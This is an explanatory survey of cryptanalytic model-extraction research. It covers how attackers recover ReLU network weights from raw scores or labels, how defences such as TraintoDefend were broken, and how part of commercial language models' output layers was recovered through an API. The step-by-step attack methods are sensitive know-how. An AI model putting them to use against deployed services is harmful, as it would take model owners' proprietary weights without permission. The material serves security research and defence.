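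Suppose a filter has the weights 3 and −2 and the bias −1. It returns 0.269 for the picture (0, 0), 0.881 for (1, 0) and 0.047 for (0, 1). Applying ln(p/(1 − p)) to each output p gives −1, 2 and −3. The first is the bias, and subtracting it from the other two gives the weights. The pictures (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1) would not have been enough, because they lie on one line and reveal only the bias and the sum of the weights.

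An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so the attack takes 785 queries. It takes no more with ten classes, because each answer then contains nine independent equations. In 2016, Tramèr and coauthors used high-precision scores to extract logistic regression models and decision trees from deployed services, as *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) recounts.

### The bend at a critical point

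A ReLU network is linear wherever none of its units switches on or off. Within such a region, an attacker could solve for the slopes of a network with $d$ inputs using $d+1$ queries, but these slopes combine the effects of all the units that are on. To isolate a single unit, the attacker needs a critical point, which is an input where that unit switches and the slopes change.

Take a network with one hidden layer that contains the unit $\max(0,\,3x_1-2x_2-1)$, and let the next layer multiply this unit's result by 1. The point (1, 1) is a critical point, since 3 − 2 − 1 = 0. The attacker queries it and a point on either side, and computes the second difference:

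$$f(x+\Delta)+f(x-\Delta)-2f(x)$$

When the first input moves by 0.1 in each direction, the unit returns 0.3 on one side and 0 on the other, so the second difference is 0.3. The same step in the second input gives 0.2. The other units don't affect these results as long as the step is too small to switch any of them, because each is then linear over that distance and its changes on the two sides cancel.

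For a unit with weights $w$ and output weight $c$, the second difference is

$$c\,|w\cdot\Delta|$$

The absolute value hides the signs, so 0.3 and 0.2 show only that the first weight is 1.5 times as large as the second in magnitude. A third measurement, with a step of 0.1 in both inputs, gives 0.1. Two weights of the same sign would have given 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the signs are opposite.

The attacker now knows that the weights are proportional to (0.3, −0.2). The bias has to make the unit's input zero at (1, 1), so on the same scale it is −0.1. These values are the true weights and bias multiplied by 0.1. If the output weight had been 4, the three measurements would have been 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, but their ratios would have been the same. Researchers call a unit's weights, up to a common factor, its signature. Measuring the signature of a unit with 784 inputs this way takes about 3,100 queries.

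### Which side of the bend is on?

The common factor could also be negative. The unit $\max(0,\,-3x_1+2x_2+1)$ bends in the same places and by the same amount, but is on where the true unit is off. If $z$ is the input to the true unit, then

$$\max(0,z)-\max(0,-z)=z$$

The two units differ by a linear function, which has a second difference of zero, so no second difference can tell them apart.

An ordinary difference between two outputs can show where the unit is on. If the network had only this unit, moving from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1) would raise the output and moving to (0.9, 1) would leave it unchanged, so the unit must be on at (1.1, 1). If the network also has a second unit, with weights (1, 1), that is on at all these points, both moves change the output. The attacker then needs a step that doesn't affect the second unit, such as (0.1, −0.1), which changes the first unit's input by 0.5.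 Adding this step to (1, 1) changes the output and subtracting it doesn't, so the first unit is on at (1.1, 0.9).

If a layer has no more units than inputs, the attacker can usually calculate such a step for each unit from the signatures alone. Once the attacker knows the signs, they can compute the hidden layer's results for any input. The output is a linear function of those results, so the attacker can find the remaining weights by solving linear equations, using answers they already have.

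### Peeling off one layer at a time

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended this to deeper networks. It compares a network to a cipher, which also applies a known series of steps with secret constants. Cryptographers attack ciphers by choosing pairs of slightly different inputs and comparing the outputs. Unlike neural networks, ciphers are designed to withstand this.

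Their attack works on one layer at a time:

1. Find critical points. The attacker picks a random line through the input space and measures the output and its slope at two places on it. If the slopes differ, at least one unit switches in between. The attacker extends the two straight pieces until they meet and queries that point. If the output is as predicted, the point is almost certainly where a single unit switches. If it isn't, the attacker divides the interval and searches each part.
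2. Recover the signatures. In the first layer, the attacker can change one input at a time. The inputs to a deeper layer all tend to move together, so the attacker takes random steps instead. The layers already recovered show how each step changes the inputs to the current layer, and linear equations give the weights.
3. Group the points by unit. At first the attacker doesn't know which unit, or even which layer, a critical point belongs to. Two points of the same unit in the current layer give the same signature, while points from deeper layers should give signatures that match nothing.
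4. Determine the sign of each unit.
5. Remove the layer. The attacker can now calculate its results, treats them as the inputs to the rest of the network, and starts again. The last layer has no ReLU and needs only linear equations.

Beyond the first layer, the signatures have gaps because about half the units of the previous layer are off at a typical input, and the weights on those units have no effect there. The attacker fills the gaps by combining signatures from several critical points. For example, one point might give the signature (6, −4, ?, 2) and another (3, −2, 5, ?). The shared entries have the same ratio, so the points probably belong to the same unit, and together they give (3, −2, 5, 1).

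Small errors also grow from layer to layer. An error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first layer's weights became $10^{-4}$ in the second, which could prevent recovery of the third. The attack therefore refines each layer before moving on. It uses the rough weights to predict critical points, searches for the true ones nearby, and recalculates the weights so that the unit's input is zero at all of them. This reduced the relative error from $2^{-15}$ to $2^{-35}$ or less.

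The attack makes several assumptions:

- The attacker knows the architecture, meaning the number of layers and the number of units in each.
- The attacker can send any numbers as input, including ones that no picture could contain.
- The model returns its raw output in full. (The attack uses a single output and can ignore any others.)
- The model calculates with 64-bit numbers.
- Every unit uses a ReLU.

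Carlini and colleagues considered only the last assumption fundamental, and even there another piecewise linear function could replace the ReLU. A smooth function would have no critical points to find. Later papers have worked on relaxing other assumptions, including *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), which uses only labels, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026).

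### Three million queries for 100,000 weights

Cryptographers measure the result with two numbers. A copy $g$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-functionally equivalent to the original $f$ on a set of inputs $S$ if

$$\Pr_{x\in S}\big[\,|f(x)-g(x)|\le\varepsilon\,\big]\ge 1-\delta$$

When $\delta = 0$, the bound $\varepsilon$ holds for every input in the set. The table gives this worst-case bound for three of the networks that Carlini and colleagues extracted. Each network's name lists the number of inputs, units in each hidden layer, and outputs.

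| Network | Weights | Queries | Worst-case output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784–128–1 | 100,480 | $2^{21.5}$, about 3 million | $2^{-24.7}$, about $4\times10^{-8}$ |
| 80–40–20–1 | 4,020 | $2^{18.5}$, about 371,000 | $2^{-40.4}$, about $7\times10^{-13}$ |
| 40–20–10–10–1 | 1,110 | $2^{17.8}$, about 228,000 | $2^{-23.4}$, about $9\times10^{-8}$ |

The first network was trained on MNIST, and the attack took less than an hour. An earlier method by Jagielski and coauthors needed only about 1.2 million queries for a network of this size, but the copy's output could be wrong by as much as 34. On two small networks with two hidden layers, the new attack needed about 60 and 240 times fewer queries than another earlier method, which failed to extract the larger one.

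These copies are far closer to the original than a trained copy could be, but the networks are small. The largest has one hidden layer, and the deepest has three.

### What no query can determine

Even a perfect attack recovers the weights only up to the reordering and positive rescaling of hidden units, which leave every output unchanged. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026) write both changes as matrix operations in *Beyond Scalar Probes*. Combined, they turn the weights $W^{(k)}$ and biases $b^{(k)}$ of layer $k$, and the weights of the next layer, into

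$$PD\,W^{(k)},\qquad PD\,b^{(k)},\qquad W^{(k+1)}D^{-1}P^{-1}$$

Here $P$ reorders the units, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of positive scaling factors. A negative factor would change the function, so the attacker has to determine the signs. The output layer's results can't be rescaled, since no later layer could compensate.

Some networks allow further changes that preserve their outputs. Two units with identical weights and biases can merge into one, and a unit that the next layer multiplies by zero can be removed. If the attacker considers only a limited set of inputs, a unit that is off for all of them has no effect, and one that is on for all of them can merge into the next layer's linear function. There may be other equivalences. Carlini and colleagues found copies whose outputs agreed with the originals' to within $2^{-45}$ on a billion test inputs, but whose weights they could not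 match to the originals' by reordering and rescaling.

None of this matters to someone who wants to use the copy. A functionally equivalent network has the same gradients with respect to the input, so it works just as well for building adversarial examples.

### Too many signs to guess

The method for determining signs requires the attacker to change one unit's input while keeping the others fixed, which soon becomes impossible in a deep network. If all the layers are equally wide and half of the first layer's units are off, small changes to the picture can move the second layer's inputs in only half as many independent directions as that layer has units. The method still works if each layer is about half as wide as the one before, but few networks are built that way.

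For other networks, Carlini and colleagues tried every combination of signs. For each combination, the attacker calculates the layer's outputs at many critical points of one unit in the next layer, then checks whether one set of weights could make that unit's input zero at all of them. A wrong combination almost never passes. The number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of units, but each extra unit doubles the computation. A layer of 20 units has about a million combinations, and a layer of 256 has $2^{256}$, or about $10^{77}$, which is too many for any computer to check.

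*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaces the search with three methods whose computation grows as a fixed power of the network's size.

The first method solves for all the signs in a layer at once. Near a given input, the change in the network's output is a sum of the changes in the layer's units, each multiplied by an unknown coefficient that is zero if the unit is off. The attacker takes enough small steps to solve for the coefficients, sees which ones are zero, and chooses the signs that turn those units off. A layer of $n$ units takes $n+1$ queries, but the method needs $n$ independent directions, so it mostly suits the first layers.

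The second method, the neuron wiggle, handles most of the other layers. From a critical point of one unit, the attacker tries the step that changes the unit's input the most, and then the opposite step. A ReLU blocks the change on the side where the unit is off, so the output should change more on the side where the unit is on.

The other units add noise. In a layer of 256, a step that moves the target's input by 1 typically moves each of the other inputs by about 1/16. Together, those 255 changes have a length of about 1, as large as the target's own. Suppose the target's change would add 3 to the output and the others add −2. The output then changes by 1 on the side where the target is on. On the other side, it changes by 2, because the others add 2 and the target adds nothing. The attacker picks the side with the larger change, which here is the wrong one. If the target had added 5, the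 changes would have been 3 and 2, and the attacker would have been right.

A unit's effect on the output varies from one critical point to another, so the attacker repeats the test at 200 points per unit and takes a majority vote. At three queries per point, a layer of 256 units requires 153,600 queries.

The vote doesn't help in the last hidden layer. Only a linear layer follows, so each unit's output weight is the same at every point, and a unit with a small output weight is hard to detect at all of them. The third method uses these fixed output weights. The attacker measures them with second differences, then solves linear equations for the signs, which takes 1,025 queries for 256 units.

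Canales-Martínez and colleagues tested their methods on a CIFAR-10 classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.25 million weights and biases. Finding all 2,048 signs took 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. But they assumed the attacker already knew every signature, so this was not a full extraction.

The neuron wiggle also depends on the ReLU outputting zero for all negative inputs. In *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied units that instead multiply a negative input by a small learned slope. Changes then get through on both sides, which makes the wiggle much less reliable. Chen and colleagues found other ways to recover both the sign and the slope, such as comparing the network's linear functions on the two sides of a critical point. They also extended the attack to models that return only the probabilities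 of the top few classes. As in ZOO, logarithms turn those probabilities into differences of logits, which bend at critical points just as the raw output does.

### Extracting eight layers from start to finish

When other researchers ran the whole attack, it stopped much earlier than the sign results suggested. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* tried to recover the fourth layer of an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 16 units each. After 36 hours, the attack had recovered the signatures of only six units, even though it started with the earlier layers already correct.

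Liu and colleagues traced such failures to two errors in how the original attack recovers signatures. One is that a critical point may not give enough information. For example, if three units of the previous layer are on but an earlier layer has only two units on, the attacker can vary the three inputs in only two independent directions, so many different signatures fit the measurements. In the fourth layer of a small MNIST network, only about 6% of the critical points determined a unique signature. Liu and colleagues therefore keep all the signatures that fit each point and look for one that fits two points of the same unit, which made at least 90% of the points usable.

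The other error occurs when points from deeper layers match each other. If the units in between have the same on-off pattern at two critical points of a deep unit, both points give the same false signature, which looks like a unit of the current layer. Liu and colleagues detect this from the shape of the set of critical points. For a unit in the first layer, this set is flat. In two dimensions it is a straight line, such as $3x_1-2x_2=1$. For a unit in a later layer, it bends wherever a unit in an earlier layer switches. The attacker predicts the set from the layers already recovered and checks about 100 places on it. If the true set departs from the prediction, it has bent where a unit the attacker hasn't recovered yet switches, so the point must belong to a deeper layer. This test misses some deep points, so the attack also discards small groups and groups that match many points already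 known to be deep.

To find the signs, they combined two of the methods of Canales-Martínez and colleagues. When the equations have too many unknowns, the highest-confidence results from the neuron wiggle remove some of them, because a unit known to be off has a coefficient of zero. On layers two to eight of the small MNIST network, the wiggle alone got 44 of 56 signs right, and the combination got all 56. On a CIFAR-10 network with eight layers of 256 units, the wiggle alone got 15 signs wrong, and the combination got none wrong. These tests started with the earlier layers already correct, because a single wrong sign usually ruins the recovery of the next layer.

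Liu and colleagues then ran complete extractions of three networks, each with eight hidden layers, on an ordinary desktop processor. They started with only the architecture and access to raw outputs.

| Training data | Units per hidden layer | Weights | Layers recovered | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | about 6,700 | all | about 300 million | 1 h 47 min |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | about 25,000 | all | about 930 million | 19 h 31 min |
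| MNIST | 16 | about 14,400 | stopped at the seventh | – | – |

In the third network, the attack recovered only 12 of the 16 signatures in the seventh layer, and those were too imprecise for it to continue.

In the first two, it recovered more than 99.6% of the weights that can affect the output. This figure overstates the attack's success, because over 90% of each network's weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to extract. In the last four hidden layers of the MNIST network, the attack recovered between 85% and 93%. Liu and colleagues therefore also report coverage, the share of the input space in which no missing weight affects the output. Coverage was 74.8% for the MNIST network and 73.5% for the CIFAR-10 network. Within the covered space, the copies' outputs had relative errors of at most about 0.003% and 0.04%, respectively.

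Each input can lie anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000, so hardly any of the input space resembles a picture. The coverage figures therefore don't show how often the copies would match the originals on real digits or photographs.

More queries would not recover all the missing weights. In the seventh layer of the MNIST network, one missing weight affects the output in 11% of the input space. The weight connects two units, and the first is off at every critical point of the second. The attack can measure weights only at critical points, so it cannot detect this weight's effect.

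The extra depth required far more queries. The 2020 attack took about 30 queries per weight on its single-hidden-layer network, while extracting the small MNIST network took about 44,000.

Liu and colleagues report that rounding errors remain the main obstacle to extracting deeper layers. Abad and colleagues reduce the effect of these errors by using all of a model's outputs instead of just one, as the original attack did. When a single unit switches, the slopes of every output change in proportion to the same weights. If the unit with weights (3, −2) feeds two outputs with weights 1 and 4, their slopes change by (3, −2) and (12, −8). Rounding disturbs each change slightly differently, so the direction that best fits all of them is usually more accurate than any one alone. This needs no extra queries, because each query already returns every output. In Abad and colleagues' tests, the method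 helped most when the model calculated with 32-bit numbers.

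## What stops exact extraction from reaching larger models?

Attacks that compute a model's weights exactly rely on conditions that deployed models rarely meet. The attacker has to know the architecture, see raw outputs calculated with 64-bit numbers, and be able to send any numbers as input. Since 2024, researchers have removed or weakened several of these conditions, but mostly on small networks and often by using many more queries.

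### What a label shows about a single unit

An attacker who sees only labels can't detect most critical points. The slopes of the logits change where a unit switches, but the label is usually the same on both sides. The attacker can detect critical points on the decision boundary, because the boundary bends where a unit switches and is flat elsewhere, where the logits are linear.

Take the unit $\max(0,\,3x_1-2x_2-1)$ again, and suppose the "block" logit exceeds the "allow" logit by

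$$x_1+3x_2-4+\max(0,\,3x_1-2x_2-1)$$

The decision boundary is where this equals zero. It is the line $x_1+3x_2=4$ while the unit is off and the line $4x_1+x_2=5$ while it is on. The lines meet at (1, 1), a critical point of the unit. Their normals (perpendicular directions), (1, 3) and (4, 1), differ by the unit's weights, (3, −2).

The attacker can learn the direction of each normal from labels, but not its length. Starting at a point on the first line, the attacker raises $x_1$ by 0.3 and finds by bisection that $x_2$ must fall by 0.1 to return to the boundary. The normal could therefore be (1, 3) or (2, 6), so the attacker can't just subtract one normal from the other. But the bend is a point on the line $3x_1-2x_2=1$, where the unit switches. A second bend from the same unit gives another point, and the two points determine the line, and therefore the unit's signature. With 784 inputs,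 each bend is a flat set with 782 dimensions, and two of these are usually enough for a unit in the first layer.

In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) built an attack that uses these bends instead of second differences. It follows a flat piece of the boundary to a bend and measures the normals on both sides. It then groups the bends by unit and recovers one layer at a time, as the raw-output attacks do. They claim that queries and computation both grow only as a fixed power of the network's size. The previous label-only attack took exponential time, and its largest targets had four hidden units.

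### Nearly a million parameters, with help

Carlini and colleagues report extracting a CIFAR-10 classifier with 832 hidden units and 935,370 parameters (weights and biases), but not from labels alone. According to *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, in their tests on trained networks they calculated the normals from the weights and read off directly which units had switched.

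They also left out the time needed to group the bends, which they estimated at weeks of computation if done naively. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, timed a sample of the comparisons and estimated that the first layer of the same network would take about 94 years with 100,000 bends.

Two methods group bends faster. At each bend, the unit's weight vector lies in the plane that contains the two normals. If two bends belong to the same first-layer unit, both planes contain its weight vector, so the four normals span three dimensions instead of four, which is quick to check. A related method estimates one direction per bend and compares the directions. It cut the time for grouping 2,000 bends from 847 hours to about a minute.

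With the second method, Chen and colleagues recovered signatures in the first two layers of the CIFAR-10 network, including 238 of the 256 in the second layer. They still used the network's gradients to find the bends, so this wasn't a label-only extraction either.

### Units that never switch off

The polynomial-time claim assumes that the attacker can find bends for every unit without too many queries. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) object in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that some units in deep layers almost never switch.

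Suppose a unit in the second layer computes $\max(0,\,2h_1+h_2+1)$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are ReLU outputs from the first layer. These outputs are never negative, so the sum is always at least 1 and the unit is on for every input. It therefore has no critical points and never bends the decision boundary.

A unit that is always off doesn't hinder the attack, because it doesn't affect the output. But a unit that is always on feeds the next layer, and the attacker can't continue accurately without its weights. If the unit only seems to be always on, the attacker could keep searching for an input that turns it off. In experiments on trained networks, Ito and colleagues found units for which this search takes exponentially more queries as depth increases.

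Their solution, cross-layer extraction, uses the fact that an always-on unit is linear. If a unit in the next layer multiplies the example's result by 3, it receives $6h_1+3h_2+3$, and the attacker can measure this combined effect at the point where the later unit switches on or off. The copy gives the same answers as the original if the always-on units stay on.

The objection therefore applies mainly to recovering each unit's own weights, which an attacker who only wants a working copy can often do without. The objection also matters less in practice if such units are rare, as Carlini and colleagues considered them to be. The three researchers who raised the objection found none when they later attacked networks with 16 units per layer.

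### Complete extraction from labels

That later attack needed a better way to find signs. In Carlini and colleagues' method, the attacker starts at a bend and follows the boundary in both directions until a unit in a later layer switches. The switch usually happens sooner on the side where the target unit is on. But the method needs many extra queries and between 100 and 1,000 bends per unit.

The new method only compares normals the attacker already has. The normal on the side where the unit is on includes the unit's own weights, so it tends to align more closely with the signature. In the example, the signature (3, −2) has a cosine of −0.26 with the normal (1, 3) and 0.67 with the normal (4, 1). The second is larger in absolute value, so the unit is on where the normal is (4, 1). Starting with (−3, 2) would flip the sign of both cosines and lead to the same conclusion.

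One bend can be misleading, so the attack combines about 50 per unit. It also corrects for the way earlier layers distort directions and for units with similar weights. In layers two to five of an MNIST network with 128 units per layer, it got 506 of 510 signs right, compared with 337 for the older method using the same bends. Both methods started with the exact signatures and earlier layers.

*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* then reports complete extractions of four trained networks, starting with only the architecture and labels.

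| Training data | Hidden layers (16 units each) | Parameters | Queries | Inputs given the same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 6 | 14,090 | 106 billion | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 14,090 | 106 billion | 99.7% |

Adding two hidden layers increased the number of parameters by only 4%, but the attack made 20 times as many queries because it collected 400,000 bends instead of 20,000. Each bend took about 264,000 queries, because measuring a normal requires a separate search for each of the 784 inputs. At 1,000 queries a second, the full 106 billion queries would take more than three years. At the hypothetical price of $0.001 per query, they would cost $106 million.

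The last column comes from 100,000 inputs of random Gaussian noise, so it doesn't show how often the copies would agree with the originals on digits or clothes. The attack also missed four of the 320 hidden units. Those four were off on at least 99% of noise inputs, but some could be on for many real pictures.

Unlike the raw-output attack in *Navigating the Deep*, this attack can recover a weight between two units even if the first is off at every critical point of the second. It does this with cross-layer extraction, which uses critical points in the next layer.

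LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, allows a more direct comparison of attacks with and without raw outputs. Chen and colleagues recovered its two convolutional layers from labels alone with 2.1 billion queries, about 13 times as many as the roughly 160 million used by an earlier attack that had raw outputs. Convolutional layers help the label-only attack because they use the same few weights at every position in the picture, so the attacker can combine bends from all positions.

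### Working out the architecture

The attacker may not need to know the architecture in advance. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* describes an attack on fully connected ReLU networks in which the attacker guesses the number of units in a layer, starting at one and increasing the guess by one each time.

If a layer has 20 units and the attacker assumes 21, one of the 21 signatures must be false, and the next layer gives the nonexistent unit a weight of zero. The number of zeros at the end of the next layer's signatures therefore shows by how many units the guess is too high. A second test uses the method for finding signs, in which exactly one of two opposite steps should leave the output unchanged. If the guess is too low, both steps change it. This test works only if no layer is wider than the one before.

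Both tests found the right architecture for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 64 units and about 55,000 parameters. Recovering both the architecture and the weights took 14 million queries with the first test and 8.4 million with the second. On three smaller networks, the attack with the first test took two to five times as many queries as an attack that was given the architecture, although the researchers supplied the correct signs in those runs. On the two networks where they also tried the second test, it took slightly fewer queries than the attack that was given the architecture. All these attacks used raw outputs.

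Convolutional layers have more settings to find, but their signatures reveal most of them. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) use the fact that each unit in such a layer depends on only a small patch of the input, so its signature is zero everywhere else. The patch size gives the filter size, and the smallest distance between patches gives how far the filter moves at each step. Patches cut off at the edge show that the layer pads its input with zeros.

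Liu and colleagues recovered every architecture they tested, using either raw outputs or labels. This took almost no extra work, because recovering the weights already produces the signatures needed. In one raw-output test, the first 210,000 of 1.5 million queries were enough to recover the architecture. The networks had only two or three convolutional layers, but keeping the architecture secret seems to be weak protection for networks of these types.

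### How rounding limits the attack

Exact extraction depends on very small differences, which rounding can hide. Near 1, neighbouring numbers are about $2\times10^{-16}$ apart in 64-bit format, about $10^{-7}$ apart in 32-bit format, and about 0.001 apart in the standard 16-bit format.

Suppose the example unit feeds an output close to 1, and the attacker moves the first input by 0.0001 to either side of (1, 1). The second difference should be 0.0003. With 64-bit numbers, the attacker can measure it to about 12 correct digits, and with 32-bit numbers to about three. With 16-bit numbers, the output 1.0003 rounds to 1, so the second difference is zero. A longer step would produce a larger difference, but it might switch other units, especially in a large network.

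Errors that grow from layer to layer also limit label-only attacks. In Chen and colleagues' label-only attack on an MNIST network with 64 units per layer, the largest error in a recovered parameter was about $5\times10^{-14}$ in the first layer, $4\times10^{-13}$ in the second and $1.4\times10^{-11}$ in the third, where the attack recovered only 26 of the 64 signatures. The error grew nearly 300-fold over two layers. At that rate, it would be about as large as the weights after another nine layers, and the attack would fail well before then.

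A service could keep calculating with 64-bit numbers and round only the outputs it returns. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Noman and coauthors that tested this. Rounding disrupted the original attack, but an adapted version recovered models by measuring slopes over longer intervals.

Label-only attacks avoid the problem of rounded outputs. Each query in a bisection gives one more binary digit of the boundary's position, so about 50 queries can locate it nearly as precisely as 64-bit inputs allow. Running the model at 16-bit precision is a greater obstacle. The logits then change in visible steps, which makes the boundary ragged at small scales, so the attacker can no longer tell a slight bend from a rounding error.

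### Training a network to resist extraction

TraintoDefend, which Kurian and Aysu proposed in 2025, makes units harder to tell apart. It adds a penalty to the training loss for differences between the weights of chosen pairs of units:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{(i,j)} \|W_i - W_j\|^2$$

Here $W_i$ is the list of weights of unit $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. If two units switch at almost the same input, one measurement mixes their weights. Attacks have to recover the first layer before the second, so protecting the first layer alone might be enough. Kurian and Aysu reported that existing attacks failed to extract their models within 48 hours.

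Wu and colleagues found that units with similar weights don't necessarily switch together. Suppose two units both have weights (3, −2) but have biases of −1 and −1.1. At the point (1, 1), the first unit is about to switch, while the second needs its input to rise by another 0.1. Raising the first coordinate by 0.01 raises both units' inputs by 0.03, which switches only the first unit, so the attacker can still measure it separately.

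The existing attack failed at a later step, when it grouped signatures by unit. It assigned two signatures to the same unit if enough of their weights had matching ratios, even if the remaining weights were very different. For example, it might group (3, −2, 5, 1) with (3, −2, 5, 4). Wu and colleagues instead find the one scaling factor that best matches all the weights, then check how much the signatures still differ. They apply the same factor to the biases, which separates units whose weights are almost identical.

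This change raised the recovery of first-layer signatures from 0% to 100% on six protected MNIST networks, with relative errors of at most about $2\times10^{-7}$. It removed the obstacle the defence relied on, although the tests used raw outputs and didn't extract the whole networks.

### Measuring the hardware

An attacker with physical access to the device can also get information from a side channel, such as the chip's power consumption, which varies slightly with the numbers the chip processes. The attacker can send known inputs, guess a weight, and predict how many 1s each product of input and weight contains in binary. The guess whose predictions best match the measured power is probably right. Because a stored weight can take only a limited number of values, a correct guess is exact and passes no error on to the next layer.

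Some guesses are hard to tell apart, though. Doubling a whole-number weight shifts the binary digits of every product without changing the number of 1s, so the weights 3 and 6 give identical predictions. The attacker then needs other measurements, such as the power used when the chip adds several products together. Noise and parallel calculations make the attack harder. Physical access is also more realistic for a phone or camera than for a model in a data centre.

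### The distance to a commercial model

The largest fully connected network completely extracted from queries alone still appears to be one with about 100,000 weights and a single hidden layer, extracted in 2020. ResNet-50, from 2015, has about 25 million weights in 50 layers. Its ReLUs and max pooling make it piecewise linear, so it has critical points, but it also has connections that skip layers, which the attacks on plain layer-by-layer networks don't handle.

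The network's input size is also a problem. A full-sized photograph has 192 times as many values as an MNIST digit. If the number of queries per bend grows in proportion, collecting 400,000 bends from labels would take about 20 trillion queries. A network of this size would probably need far more than 400,000 bends.

Many newer models, including most large language models, use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, so they have no critical points. Chen and colleagues mention extraction attacks on networks with other activation functions, but those attacks need a different way to isolate each unit.

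Even a small ReLU network would be much harder to extract through an ordinary image service, because pixel values are whole numbers. A bisection between black and white would end after about eight queries instead of 50. In the example with the normal (1, 3), the attacker would know the return distance of 0.1 only to within about 4%, which is far too rough to recover the first layer exactly, let alone later layers.

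## What does a language model's API reveal about its weights?

Most large language models have a purely linear last layer and no critical points for an attacker to find. The linearity lets an attacker recover most of that layer without knowing anything about the earlier ones. In March 2024, two groups of researchers showed this on commercial models using only the API, the interface through which customers' programs send prompts and receive replies.

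To choose the next token, a language model first turns the prompt into a list of $h$ numbers, the hidden vector $g$. It then multiplies this by a matrix $W$ that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = Wg$$

The result $z$ contains one logit for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax turns these into probabilities. The hidden size $h$ is typically a few thousand, while the vocabulary can have 100,000 tokens. Every $z$ is a weighted sum of the $h$ columns of $W$, so all the logit vectors a model can produce lie in a space of at most $h$ dimensions.

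### Five tokens and two hidden numbers

Take a model with a vocabulary of five and a hidden size of two:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\1&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

One prompt gives the hidden vector (2, 1) and the logits (2, 1, 3, 1, 0). A second gives (1, 3) and (1, 3, 4, −2, 5), and a third gives (0, 5) and (0, 5, 5, −5, 10). An attacker who sees only the logits can notice that subtracting the first list from twice the second gives the third. Every further prompt will give a linear combination of the first two lists, so the hidden size must be two.

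With thousands of lists and some rounding error, the attacker needs singular value decomposition, a standard method that splits a matrix into independent directions and gives each one a size, called its singular value. For the three lists above, the singular values are 15.1, 4.0 and 0. Two are nonzero, so the hidden size is 2. In a real model, rounding makes the surplus values small instead of zero, so the attacker looks for a sharp drop. The attacker must collect more than $h$ logit vectors to see it.

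The same lists also reveal most of the matrix. The first two, side by side, are equal to $W$ times the two hidden vectors:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\\3&4\\1&-2\\0&5\end{pmatrix}=W\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The attacker knows the matrix on the left but not the small one on the right. With more than $h$ lists, the decomposition $Q = U\Sigma V^\top$ of all the collected logits gives $U\Sigma = WG$, where $G$ is an unknown invertible $h \times h$ matrix. The extra lists make the result more precise.

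Queries can't fully determine $G$, because a model with the last layer $WG$ and the hidden vectors $G^{-1}g$ would return the same logits. This gap is small compared with the size of $W$. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a vocabulary of 101,281 and a hidden size of 1,536, so $W$ has about 156 million entries and $G$ has only 2.4 million.

### Ada, Babbage and GPT-3.5

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) first tried this attack on six open models and estimated the hidden size to within one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 instead of 768, because the other eleven directions were so weak that rounding hid them. With OpenAI's permission, they then attacked five of its commercial models.

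| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | \$1 | \$4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | \$2 | \$12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | \$2 | \$12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | \$200 | \$2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | \$800 | \$8,000 (estimate) |

Finding the size takes fewer queries because the attacker needs the logits of only slightly more than $h$ tokens for each prompt, rather than those of the whole vocabulary.

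OpenAI confirmed all five sizes, but asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. For Ada and Babbage, the researchers also compared the recovered matrices with the real ones, after choosing the $G$ that aligned them best. The typical error per weight was 0.0005 for Ada and 0.0007 for Babbage. In their tests on open models, a random matrix was off by about 0.02. The researchers then deleted the data.

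Carlini and colleagues call the recovered layer a relatively small part of the model but give no percentage. Open models give a rough idea of the share. Pythia-1.4B has the same hidden size as Babbage and a vocabulary of about 50,000, so its last layer holds about 7% of its weights. The share falls to about 2% for LLaMA 7B and 0.4% for LLaMA 65B, because the rest of the model grows faster than the last layer as models get larger.

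### From five scores to the whole vocabulary

None of these APIs returned logits. OpenAI's API returned the logarithms of the probabilities (logprobs) of the five most likely tokens. It also let users add a chosen number, the logit bias, to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Developers use the logit bias to block certain words or steer a reply.

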